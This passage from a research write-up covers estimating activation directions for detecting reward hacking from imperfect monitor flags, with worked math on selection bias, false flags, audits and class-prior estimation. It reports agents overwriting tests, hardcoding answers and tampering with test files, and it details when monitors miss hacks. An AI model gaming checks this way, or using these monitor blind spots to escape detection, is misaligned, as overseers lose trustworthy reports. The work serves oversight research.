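Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the models named the type of hack once they had detected one. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for exploits of the test suite and from 0 to 0.4 for types that depend on context, such as leaked information or misuse of tools. These scores are indirect evidence about flagging because they leave out the hacks the models missed. Deshpande and colleagues got more direct evidence by reading the missed hacks. Detectors often called a trajectory benign because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. In data flagged this way, b would contain a component for the user's objections.

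Naming the type of hack also got harder as the share of hacks in a group rose from 10 to 75 percent. If the same holds for detection, a monitor that compares attempts at the same problem would become less reliable as hacking spreads, which is when b does the most damage.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 3,632 hacks that models produced when asked to get past a task's checks. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, then measured how much worse a GPT-5.4 judge became at telling hacks from legitimate solutions. The AUC fell most for the hacks that look most like legitimate work, by 0.04 for trivially simple methods that happened to pass and by 0.03 for solutions that met the letter of the specification but not its intent. The drops are small, but they imply that flags for these types depend more on what the agent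 admits in its reasoning than flags for other types do.

Research agents leave far longer transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench to test monitors on them. Its 169 trajectories all contain a hack, but the median trajectory has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight monitors, found 73 percent of the hacked commands in an average trajectory, and 70 percent of the commands it flagged were part of the hack. The weakest monitor found 33 percent of the hacked commands.

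A language model inserted 128 of the 169 hacks into honest trajectories, so they may differ from hacks the agents would have produced themselves. The other 41 arose naturally, but Li and colleagues found them by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the transcripts before people checked its candidates. The natural part of HackBench therefore has its own selection bias, because it leaves out any hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

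Whether a monitor catches a hack also depends on the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares how often monitors caught hacks by differently trained models on two sets of impossible coding tasks, and the differences came mostly from which tasks each model hacked on. Length may also matter. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judge models recognized 84 to 88 percent of successful attempts among the shortest third of web-agent trajectories, but 18 to 48 percent among the longest. Those judges were looking for success, not hacks, and the analysis does not isolate the effect of length.

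### Weighting the flags

A developer who knows e(x) can undo the selection by weighting each flagged hack by 1/e(x). A flagged hack that had a one-in-ten chance of being flagged then counts for itself and nine hacks that the monitor missed. Each hack's average weight is e(x) · 1/e(x) = 1, so the weighted average of F is μ₊ and b disappears. Bekker and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training classifiers.

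Suppose there are 100 hacks of each type and the monitor catches 90 percent of the overwriting and 10 percent of the special-casing. F then contains 90 overwriting hacks and 10 special-casing hacks. Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 bring the total weight of each type back to 100. The weighting also adds noise, because ten rollouts now carry half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives only about 36 for the 100 flagged rollouts.

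If the developer uses an estimate ê(x) instead, each hack counts e(x)/ê(x) times on average. If ê(x) is off by the same factor everywhere, that factor cancels when the developer divides by the total weight, so they need only the relative chances of a flag, not c.

Weighting fails completely where e(x) is zero. If the monitor never catches special-casing, F contains no special-casing rollout to weight up. For example, Kezendirane's judge flagged none of 25 episodes of an exploit its prompt had not named, so no reweighting of F would have recovered that exploit.

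Estimating e(x) from F and U alone is also hard, because an unflagged rollout may be honest or may be a hack that the monitor tends to miss. Bekker and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if e(x) depends on fewer features than the class does. If it depends only on the task, for example, a developer can treat each task separately, because every hack within a task is equally likely to be flagged. Estimating how many unflagged hacks each task contains still requires a further assumption. For features with many values, Bekker and colleagues propose alternating between estimating which rollouts are hacks and estimating e(x).

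*PUe* (2026) warns that such estimates can collapse, with e(x) near 1 for flagged examples and near 0 for unflagged ones. All the flagged examples would then have weights close to 1, so the developer would get nearly the uncorrected average while believing they had corrected it.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) assumes instead that e(x) changes more smoothly with x than the class probability does. It takes the shape of e(x) from psychophysics, where the chance that a person notices a signal rises along an S-shaped curve as the signal gets stronger. This is plausible for a human reviewer, who is more likely to notice a more conspicuous hack. It fits poorly for a rule that searches for a redefined run_tests(), because e(x) then jumps from 0 to 1.

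### Testing and auditing the flags

Teisseyre and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether flags are random. It uses the fact that random flagging makes the flagged examples and all positives follow the same distribution, and it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell flagged from unflagged examples.
2. Given the class prior π, take the flagged examples and add the unflagged ones that score highest, until the set is as large as the number of positives should be.
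3. Flag members of this set at random, at the observed rate, and measure how far the randomly flagged examples differ from the whole set. Repeat many times.
4. Reject random flagging if the real flags differ from the set more than nearly all the random ones do.

They try four measures of the difference between the two groups. One compares each feature separately, and another is based on how well a simple classifier can tell the groups apart. In their experiments, the test detected several kinds of selective flagging and usually kept false rejections at the intended rate.

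However, the second step infers the positives from the flags. If the monitor catches only overwriting, the classifier will learn to recognize overwriting, and the set will consist mostly of rollouts that resemble it. Special-casing hacks that the classifier misclassifies as honest work never enter the set, so the test cannot compare them with the flags. A rejection is still informative, but a pass is only weak evidence about types of hack that the monitor never catches.

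A random audit avoids this. The developer draws rollouts with known probabilities φ(x), all above zero, and has people review them. For the hacks that reviewers find, e(x) equals φ(x), so the weights are known by design. This assumes that reviewers recognize hacks, including subtle ones.

Ameur and colleagues use such audits to estimate how often agents succeed. On a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, correcting a judge's verdicts with one fixed pair of error rates left a bias of up to 0.245 in the estimated success rates. Combining the verdicts with random audits kept the bias below 0.003. Their estimator remains unbiased even if the model that predicts the unaudited verdicts is wrong. The same weights can be used to average activations, though Ameur and colleagues did not do this.

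The drawback is that random audits find few hacks. If 2 percent of rollouts are hacks, auditing 1,000 at random will turn up about 20. With the dimensions and noise assumed for the earlier table of flag counts, a direction computed from 20 hacks would have a cosine of about 0.32 with δ. A developer can improve on this by auditing suspicious rollouts more often, as long as every rollout keeps some chance of selection.

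We can also use the audit to estimate weights for the larger set of existing flags. Suppose the 20 hacks include ten of each type, and the monitor had caught nine of the overwriting hacks and one of the special-casing hacks. This is good evidence of selective flagging. But one catch in ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the weight for special-casing would be very uncertain.

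If the flags pass these checks, leaving them unweighted has advantages. When Teisseyre and colleagues compared two classification methods on data with random flags, the one that allowed for selective flagging took longer to train and was usually no more accurate. On one image dataset, its accuracy was 72 percent, while the method that assumed random flags reached 81 percent.

### Using several detectors

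A second detector helps most if it checks different evidence from the first. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied eight models on coding problems with faulty tests. A judge model checked the final code for hardcoded answers, and a separate audit recorded any change to the test files. Without any intervention, the models produced 85 hacks in 360 attempts, 50 involving hardcoding and 35 involving tampering with the tests. A developer with only the file audit would have flagged the tampering and left every case of hardcoding in the unlabeled pool.

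Detectors that use the same evidence overlap more in what they catch. If two monitors each caught 60 percent of hacks and their misses were independent, together they would catch 84 percent. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models from seven families gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges when they classified how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

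*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On TRACE, the three best detectors agreed with one another on about 91 percent of verdicts. A panel of similar models may therefore flag more hacks while keeping much of the same b.

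With three judges, we can estimate each judge's error rates without human labels, under conditions set out by Ameur and colleagues. The most demanding condition is that the judges' errors are independent once the truth and the features of the trajectory are known. Two judges are generally not enough. If a hidden factor makes all three judges miss the same hacks, the estimates are wrong, and we cannot tell by how much from the judges' verdicts alone.

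A weaker model can sometimes catch behavior that stronger models miss. In RH-Detect, GPT-5 Nano was only 58 percent accurate on reward tampering but 79 percent accurate on exploits of the environment, the reverse of the stronger models' pattern. It also flagged 35 percent of clean examples, so adding its flags to F would bring in many false positives along with the missed exploits.

The pattern of a monitor's errors also matters when the monitor penalizes hacks during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of similar accuracy.

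### Matching the unlabeled rollouts

The remedies so far change F. A developer can also change what they subtract from it. Instead of using the average of the whole pool, they compare each flagged rollout with unlabeled rollouts from the same task. Within task k, the difference is

mean_k(F) − mean_k(U) = (1 − π_k)δ_k + b_k

where every quantity refers to that task alone. Averaging these differences over the flagged rollouts removes whatever distinguishes one task from another, whether it came from where the model hacks or from where the monitor looks.

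Suppose the monitor in the earlier toy example, with hacks split evenly between tasks A and B, catches hacks only on task A. Those hacks are at (9, 4), so b is (3, 0). With 30 percent hacks, the unmatched difference is (5.1, 2.8), which has a cosine of 0.91 with δ. Subtracting the mean of the task A pool, (6.9, 1.2), instead gives (2.1, 2.8), which points exactly along δ.

Flagged rollouts can come from very few tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at one task. Subtracting the average of the other trajectories from the average of these four would mostly produce a direction for that task. Subtracting the average of other attempts at the same task instead would remove its topic, but the estimate would still be noisy with only four flags.

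Developers can match on other variables in the same way:

- **Checkpoint.** A model's activations change during training. If most flags come from late checkpoints and the pool covers the whole run, the difference includes what training changed. The groups of attempts in GRPO are convenient here because they share both the task and the checkpoint.
- **Length.** If a judge misses hacks in long transcripts, F will contain too many short ones. Comparing short rollouts with short rollouts removes that difference.
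- **Position.** With one hacked command in 264, an average over the whole rollout would bury the hack. A developer can use the activations at the flagged command and compare them with commands at a similar point in unlabeled rollouts. (Comparing commands within the same rollout is another option, with problems of its own.)

Matching needs enough unlabeled rollouts in each cell, and requiring the same task, checkpoint and length can leave very few. Quan and colleagues faced this problem when they selected clean runs to accompany 286 hacking runs from one dataset. They looked first for a run by the same model on the same task, then for one from the same family of tasks, and finally accepted any run that reviewers had judged normal. Each step makes a match easier to find but allows more differences between the hacking run and its match.

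Some variables are also consequences of hacking. A model that overwrites the tests may finish early because it skipped the real work, in which case matching on length would remove part of the behavior along with the bias. Matching on task is safer because the task is fixed before the model acts. But if nearly every attempt at a task is a hack, π_k is close to 1 and the comparison yields little except b_k, so the developer should leave that task out.

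Matching cannot remove selection within a cell. If the monitor catches overwriting and misses special-casing on every task, each comparison contains the same bias of (2, −1.5), and averaging over a thousand tasks does not reduce it. A developer could match on the type of hack only if they knew the type of every unlabeled rollout, which would mean they had already found the hidden hacks. To correct this part of b, they need at least some examples of the missed type, from an audit or from a detector that uses different evidence.

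## Wrong flags and what they do to the direction

A monitor can miss hacks, which leaves them in U, and it can flag honest rollouts, which puts them in F. The formulas so far include missed hacks but not wrong flags. Wrong flags also shorten the vector, and they change its direction if the monitor tends to mistake one kind of honest work for hacking.

### Random and systematic false flags

The false-flag rate ε is the share of F that is honest. If those honest rollouts are a random sample of all honest rollouts, and the correct flags are a random sample of all hacks, the average of F is (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋. Subtracting the pool's average gives

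mean(F) − mean(U) = (1 − π − ε)δ

In the toy model, where hacks average (6, 4) and honest rollouts (3, 0), setting π = 0.3 and ε = 0.2 gives F an average of 0.8·(6, 4) + 0.2·(3, 0) = (5.4, 3.2). Subtracting the pool's average of (3.9, 1.2) leaves (1.5, 2.0), which is half of δ and so points in the right direction. The sampling error does not shrink along with the signal, so the developer needs about (0.7/0.5)² ≈ 2 times as many flags as if all flags were correct. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) makes the same point about training on mixed samples, where impurity leaves the target correct but still hurts when data are limited.

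The vector reverses only if π + ε exceeds 1, meaning hacks are rarer in F than in U. This happens only if the monitor flags honest rollouts at a higher rate than hacks.

False flags do the most damage when hacking is rare, because honest rollouts then make up a larger share of the flagged ones. That share is the false-flag rate, ε, which differs from the false-alarm rate, the share of honest rollouts that get flagged. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and flags 1 percent of honest rollouts. If 300 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, it flags 270 hacks and 7 honest rollouts, so ε is under 3 percent. If only 20 are hacks, it flags 18 hacks and about 10 honest rollouts, so ε is 35 percent.

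Monitors probably don't choose honest rollouts at random, though. If the false flags are of a particular kind with average μ_h, the result is

mean(F) − mean(U) = (1 − π − ε)δ + ε(μ_h − μ₋)

For example, a monitor may mistake honest failures for hacks. The second term then points from average honest work toward failure. Suppose honest failures in the toy model average (7, −3). Then μ_h − μ₋ is (4, −3), which is as long as δ and perpendicular to it. With π = 0.3, the direction changes as follows:

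| ε | mean(F) − mean(U) | Cosine with δ | Hacks, score above average honest work | Honest failures, score above average honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.1, 2.8) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (2.2, 2.1) | 0.99 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.93 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | (2.5, 0) | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

At a false-flag rate of 10 percent, the error hardly matters. At 40 percent, honest failures score higher than hacks.

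The damage also depends on how common failure is. If a share q of honest rollouts fail, then μ_h − μ₋ equals (1 − q) times the difference between honest failures and honest successes. On tasks so hard that nearly every honest attempt fails, the term almost vanishes, because an honest failure there is close to a typical honest rollout. On easy tasks it has nearly its full effect. (If the correct flags are selective as well, the formula gains the term (1 − ε)b.)

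### Which measures survive wrong flags

Developers also use flags to compare candidate directions, such as those from different layers. Wrong flags can make this comparison unreliable, depending on the measure and the kind of errors in the flags.

The simplest theory assumes class-conditional noise, in which every positive has the same chance of losing its label and every negative has the same chance of wrongly gaining one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies a closely related model with two samples, in which a fixed share of each sample comes from the other class. If errors are random, F and U fit this model, with contamination rates ε and π. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) notes that the model covers both class-conditional noise and positive-unlabeled learning.

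To see why AUC survives, draw one rollout from F and one from U. With probability (1 − ε)(1 − π), they are a hack and an honest rollout, in that order, and the hack scores higher with probability AUC. With probability επ, the order is reversed. Otherwise both belong to the same class, and either is equally likely to score higher. Adding these cases gives

AUC measured on F and U = (1 − π − ε) · true AUC + (π + ε)/2

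Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove this in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. With π = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, a direction with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of 0.725, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.70. A perfect direction would reach only 0.75, but better directions still score higher. The same formula holds for balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

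Accuracy measured against the flags can rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, and a monitor flags a random 90 of them and nothing else. A detector that identifies exactly the 300 hacks disagrees with the flags on 210 rollouts, so its measured accuracy is 79 percent. A detector that labels every rollout as clean disagrees on only 90 and scores 91 percent. Balanced error, the average of the error rates on flagged and unflagged rollouts, ranks them correctly, with 0.12 for the first detector and 0.50 for the second.

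The reason is that class-conditional noise preserves the order of probabilities but not their size. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, write the chance that an example carries a positive label as

(1 − α − β)η + β

where η is the chance that it really is positive, α the chance that a positive loses its label and β the chance that a negative gains one. In the example, α is 0.7 and β is 0, so no rollout has more than a 30 percent chance of a flag. A classifier with the usual cutoff of 50 percent would never raise an alarm.

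These guarantees apply to the measures themselves, but developers train a classifier by minimizing a smoother substitute, called a loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the guarantee carries over if the loss at z and the loss at −z always add up to the same number. Logistic regression's loss does not meet this condition. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that the only convex losses that still rank classifiers correctly when both classes are mislabeled at the same rate are essentially linear. With both classes weighted equally, minimizing such a loss over vectors of a fixed length gives the difference in means. This is another reason to prefer the difference in means to logistic regression when some flags are wrong.

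The guarantees weaken when the chance of an error depends on the example, so that α and β in the formula above become α(x) and β(x). Suppose 90 percent of the rollouts with activations typical of special-casing are hacks, but the monitor misses 95 percent of those hacks. If it flags none of the other rollouts in this group, it flags 0.9 · 0.05 = 4.5 percent of the group. Suppose also that only 5 percent of the rollouts with activations typical of honest failures are hacks, but the monitor flags 40 percent of this second group. Rollouts in the second group are then about nine times as likely to be flagged, so a detector that correctly ranked the first group higher would get a worse AUC on the flags than one that ranked the second group higher.

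In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) work out what survives when the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. The table combines their results with those for simpler noise. "Survives" means the classifier or ranking that is best on the noisy labels is also best on the true ones, provided the method is flexible enough to find it.

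| Chance of a wrong label | Plain accuracy | Balanced error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every example | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Fixed for each class | No guarantee | Survives | Survives |
| Depends on the example but not its class | Survives | No guarantee | Survives if errors are most common on borderline cases |
| Depends on both | No guarantee | No guarantee | Survives if, in addition, the two error rates differ in a particular way |

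The condition for AUC fits a careful human reviewer, who errs mostly on hard cases, but not a monitor that overlooks a whole type of hack or regularly flags failures.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove that, without further assumptions, no method that learns from noisy labels alone can be relied on to beat chance on examples where the best guess from those labels differs from the truth. They also found that such examples can be rare. On a ten-class image dataset where people had mislabeled 40 percent of the training images, a linear classifier that ignored the problem reached 95.7 percent accuracy. It used fixed features from a pretrained image model, much as a probe uses a language model's activations. With only two classes, the same error rate would leave the right label a much smaller lead, because the errors would all fall on one wrong label, whereas with ten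 classes they can spread over nine.

### Telling hacks from honest failures

Kezendirane measured how often monitors confuse hacking with honest failure in five preregistered studies. The agent has to check fictional orders against delivery records. The score it sees is the share of submitted orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing required orders from the submission or marking orders complete without checking them.

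A program labels each episode, so the labels do not depend on anyone's opinion. It replays the episode in a fresh simulator and looks for either form of cheating. It then undoes the cheating in the final state and recomputes the score. If the score falls, the cheating had inflated it.

Three scripted episodes show why this is necessary. In each, the agent gets a perfect score of 1.0 but completes only three of the six orders correctly, so the gap between score and progress is 0.5. In the first episode, the agent tries all six orders and makes honest mistakes on three. In the second, it does three and marks all six complete. In the third, it does three and removes the rest. Undoing the cheating lowers the score to 0.5 in the second and third episodes, but the score in the first stays at 1.0.

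The first study used 60 episodes from a Llama 3.1 8B agent that had not been told to cheat. Of these, 14 were attempts to cheat, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. The study left out the other two, which involved another kind of exploit. The monitors were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The second study gave the same episodes to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with two different prompts. The narrow prompt defined manipulation as the two known ways of cheating, and the broad one defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress.

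The last two columns of the table show how each monitor's flags would affect a direction. The calculation uses all 58 episodes as the pool, so π is 0.24.

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | ε | 1 − π − ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, broad prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Llama 8B, narrow prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
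| Gemini, broad prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Two-rule program | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt only traded missed hacks for false alarms. With the narrow prompt, it caught nearly every hack, but most of its flags were wrong. The useful part of the vector would shrink to a ninth of δ, and a developer would need almost 50 times as many flags as with a monitor that made no false ones. Gemini did much better, though the evidence is thin. Its AUC for separating cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.93. The small monitor's AUC was 0.64 with the broad prompt and 0.70 with the narrow one.

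The small monitor falsely flagged successes as well as failures, including four of nine honest successes. The fourth study tested this on 300 episodes from a 3-billion-parameter agent, after a third study to find a task version of suitable difficulty. With the narrow prompt, the 8B monitor flagged 48 percent of 162 honest failures and 35 percent of 113 honest successes. In 160 of the 162 failures, the score was below the agent's real progress, so an inflated score cannot explain the flags. False flags like these would mostly shorten the vector and, to a lesser extent, turn it toward failure. The agent attempted to cheat only four times, so the study provides little evidence about how well the monitor catches hacks.

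In the fifth study, Gemini flagged none of the 25 episodes of an unnamed exploit in which the agent completed orders outside its assignment, even with the broad prompt. In one condition of that study, it also flagged 7 of 25 honest failures. A flagged set built from those verdicts would contain 7 honest rollouts and no hacks. With ε = 1 and π = 0.5, the factor in front of δ is −0.5, so the vector would point away from the exploit, even though Gemini was the better of the two models.

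The 8B monitor flagged all 25 examples of the exploit and, when given only the log of actions, none of the honest failures. But all 25 of its explanations described the agent removing required orders, which it had not done. The flags would have produced a good direction on this dataset, but there is little reason to expect them to be accurate on another dataset. When the monitor was also given a summary of what each action had changed, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

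All these results come from one synthetic task with small agents, and a single script generated every example of the unnamed exploit. Gemini ran with minimal thinking, so a stronger monitor might well recognize the exploit.

### Corrupted data for steering vectors

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures how wrong examples affect steering. It covers three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviors, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. For each behavior, Anderson and colleagues computed a difference in means from 800 contrastive pairs and corrupted up to 40 percent of them. They replaced pairs with random strings of characters, swapped the two labels within a pair, or substituted pairs from a different behavior.

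When a share κ of the pairs is corrupted, simple algebra gives the expected result for each kind of corruption. Random strings add nothing on average, so they should leave (1 − κ)δ. Each swapped pair contributes −δ, which leaves (1 − 2κ)δ. Pairs for another behavior with direction δ′ give (1 − κ)δ + κδ′. The table applies these formulas with κ = 0.3, assuming that δ′ is as long as δ and using two of the cosines between behaviors that Anderson and colleagues measured.

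| Corruption of 30 percent of pairs | Length relative to δ | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Swapped labels | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pairs for an opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Pairs for a related behavior (cosine 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The measurements showed the same pattern. Random strings and swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, while pairs for another behavior also changed its direction. Steering remained mostly effective until 10 to 20 percent of the pairs were corrupted. Beyond that, swapped labels weakened it considerably, partly because Anderson and colleagues kept the steering strength fixed. They note that swapped labels would barely affect steering if the strength were retuned.

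Pairs for another behavior had a more worrying effect, because steering often induced that behavior too. When the two behaviors were related, steering toward the intended one sometimes even improved, so a developer who tested only for the intended behavior would not notice the other. Flagged honest failures most resemble this kind of corruption, because they also share a feature that pulls the vector toward it.

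The tolerance of 10 to 20 percent does not apply to hidden hacks in a pool, because a swapped pair counts twice, putting an honest example among the positives and a hack among the negatives. Swapping 40 percent of the labels leaves 0.2δ, while a pool with 40 percent hidden hacks and correct flags leaves 0.6δ. Above 50 percent, swapped labels reverse the vector, which hidden hacks alone can never do. A swapped pair still cancels the topic its two members share, but a falsely flagged rollout has no partner, so its topic, length and difficulty all enter the average of F.

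### Robust averages

Instead of finding the wrong examples, a developer can use an average that is less sensitive to them. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the center. Anderson and Phillips (2025) implemented it as follows in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*:

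1. Take half of the points, split them into ten groups and average each group. In every coordinate, take the median of the ten averages. This gives a rough center.
2. Measure how far every point is from the rough center, and set aside the farthest ones, up to the share expected to be corrupted.
3. Add up the offsets from the center for the remaining points in the other half, divide by the total number of points, and shift the center by the result.

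With this estimator, steering vectors from data with up to 30 percent random strings worked as well as those from clean data. It also recovered much of the vector length lost to swapped labels and reduced the influence of opposed behaviors. It was less reliable for related behaviors. In one case, it treated the genuine examples as outliers, and the resulting vector was closer to the injected behavior than the ordinary average was. Most of the other robust estimators did no better than the ordinary average, and some found no outliers. Using ten times as many pairs did not change these results.

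In high dimensions, an example's distance from the average is weak evidence of whether its flag is wrong. If activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every point is about √4096 = 64 from the average. Anderson and Phillips point out that wrong examples can be at this normal distance and still form a tight cluster. If 10 percent of F formed such a cluster, they could shift its average by about 6.4, more than the length of 5 assumed for δ in the earlier table of flag counts. False flags are unlikely to cluster quite so tightly, but repeated attempts at a single task might come close.

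With the narrow prompt, 65 percent of the 8B monitor's flags were wrong, so a robust average would tend to settle on the honest examples, which are the majority. Removing outliers can also make the selection bias worse. If a monitor catches 90 overwriting hacks and 10 special-casing ones, the 10 are the outliers, and removing them would discard the only examples of a type that the monitor usually misses.

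If the flagged set has a few hundred rollouts, having people read them all is probably better. Reviewers can remove the false flags without discarding rare hacks. The rollouts they reject can also serve as known honest examples of the kind that the monitor wrongly flags as hacking.

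## Estimating how many hidden cases the pool contains

A developer needs to know π, the share of hacks in the pool, to work out how many of a detector's alarms are right, but not to compute a direction or compare it with others. Flags and unlabeled rollouts alone give only an upper limit on π, and that limit depends on flagging being random. Auditing a random sample requires weaker assumptions, but the developer has to check many rollouts when hacks are rare.

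### What depends on π

Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a rollout's projection onto the direction exceeds a threshold, and it fires on 90 percent of F and 12 percent of U. If the flags are correct and random, the rate on F is the detector's recall, the share of all hacks it catches. The rate on U combines caught hacks with false alarms, so

false-alarm rate = (firing rate on U − π × recall) / (1 − π)

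precision = π × recall / firing rate on U

where precision is the share of alarms that are hacks. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove both formulas. When all flags are correct, solving the earlier formula for the AUC measured on F and U gives

true AUC = (observed AUC − π/2) / (1 − π)

If the observed AUC is 0.90, the same measurements have very different meanings depending on π:

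| π | False-alarm rate | Precision | True AUC | Factor that restores the length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.4% | 15% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 7.9% | 38% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 3.3% | 75% | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.13 | 0.3% | 98% | 0.96 | 1.15 |

The length of δ barely changes, but the detector's alarms could be mostly false or almost all correct. For the same reason, a developer needs to know π to find the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

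If a share ε of the flags is wrong, the firing rate on F no longer equals the recall. Jain, White and Radivojac give corrections for this case too. With π = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, the recall in this example would be 95 percent and the false-alarm rate would be 2.8 percent.

### Why the flags do not determine π

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 200 hacks in a batch of 100,000 rollouts. The batch may contain 400 hacks, of which the monitor flagged half, or 2,000, of which it flagged a tenth. Bekker and colleagues note that missing flags can be explained either by hacks being rare (a low class prior) or by the monitor flagging only a small share of them (a low label frequency).

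The activations rule out some values of π. Suppose a developer sorts rollouts by a detector's score and finds the shares in the first two columns below. If the hidden hacks are distributed like F, subtracting π times F from U should leave the honest rollouts.

| Score | Share of F | Share of U | U − 0.05·F | U − 0.15·F | U − 0.20·F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 × ½ = 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
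| Middle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |

π cannot be 0.20, because that would leave a negative number of honest rollouts with high scores. It could be 0.15, in which case every high-scoring rollout is a hack. It could also be 0.05, in which case two thirds of them are honest rollouts that happen to look like hacks. The data fit both equally well.

Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that this holds in general. Every value of π above zero fits the data equally well, up to a maximum. That maximum is the smallest ratio of the pool's density to the flagged density anywhere in the space, which here is 0.06/0.40 = 0.15. Their algorithm, AlphaMax, looks for the point where the fit begins to get worse as π increases.

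### When the upper limit is the answer

Most estimators return this maximum. It equals π divided by the share of hacks in the purest region, so it is exact if some region contains only hacks. If the purest region is 20 percent honest, the estimate is 25 percent too high.

The weakest of the usual assumptions is irreducibility, which Blanchard and colleagues use. It requires that the distribution of honest rollouts is not itself a mixture that contains the distribution of hacks. Equivalently, there must be regions where honest rollouts become arbitrarily rare relative to hacks. Other methods make stronger assumptions:

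| Condition | What it requires | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No activations are typical of both classes | Some special-casing looks just like ordinary code |
| Anchor set | Some region contains hacks and no honest rollouts | Both classes are normally distributed, so each extends everywhere |
| Separability | A function of the kind the method can use picks out only hacks | Honest rollouts surround the only pure region, and the method can draw only straight boundaries |
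| Irreducibility | Honest rollouts become arbitrarily rare, relative to hacks, somewhere | Hacks vary much less than honest rollouts |

Two normal distributions can violate the anchor condition and still be irreducible. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example in which their means differ and the positives vary at least as much as the negatives. In that case, nearly every rollout far enough out on the hacks' side is a hack, but few rollouts lie that far out. Without an anchor set, the estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly.

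Irreducibility fails if the hacks are more alike than the honest rollouts. Suppose scores average 2 for hacks with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for honest rollouts with a standard deviation of 2. Honest rollouts then outnumber hacks at both extremes. The ratio of the honest density to the hack density is lowest at a score of about 2.7, where it is still 0.26. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that if this minimum ratio is β, the estimate of π is too high by (1 − π)β. If π is 0.10, the estimate in this example would be 0.33.

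Yao and colleagues also note that nobody can check irreducibility without a sample of known negatives. They propose moving the small part of the pool that looks most like the positives into the positive sample before estimating. This creates an anchor set but adds a small bias. In their example, where the true value is 0.5, it lowers an estimate of 0.7 to about 0.5. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give a weaker condition under which π is still identifiable and a resampling method that adapts existing estimators to it. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes that π is known and still refers readers to these older methods when it isn't.

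### The main estimators

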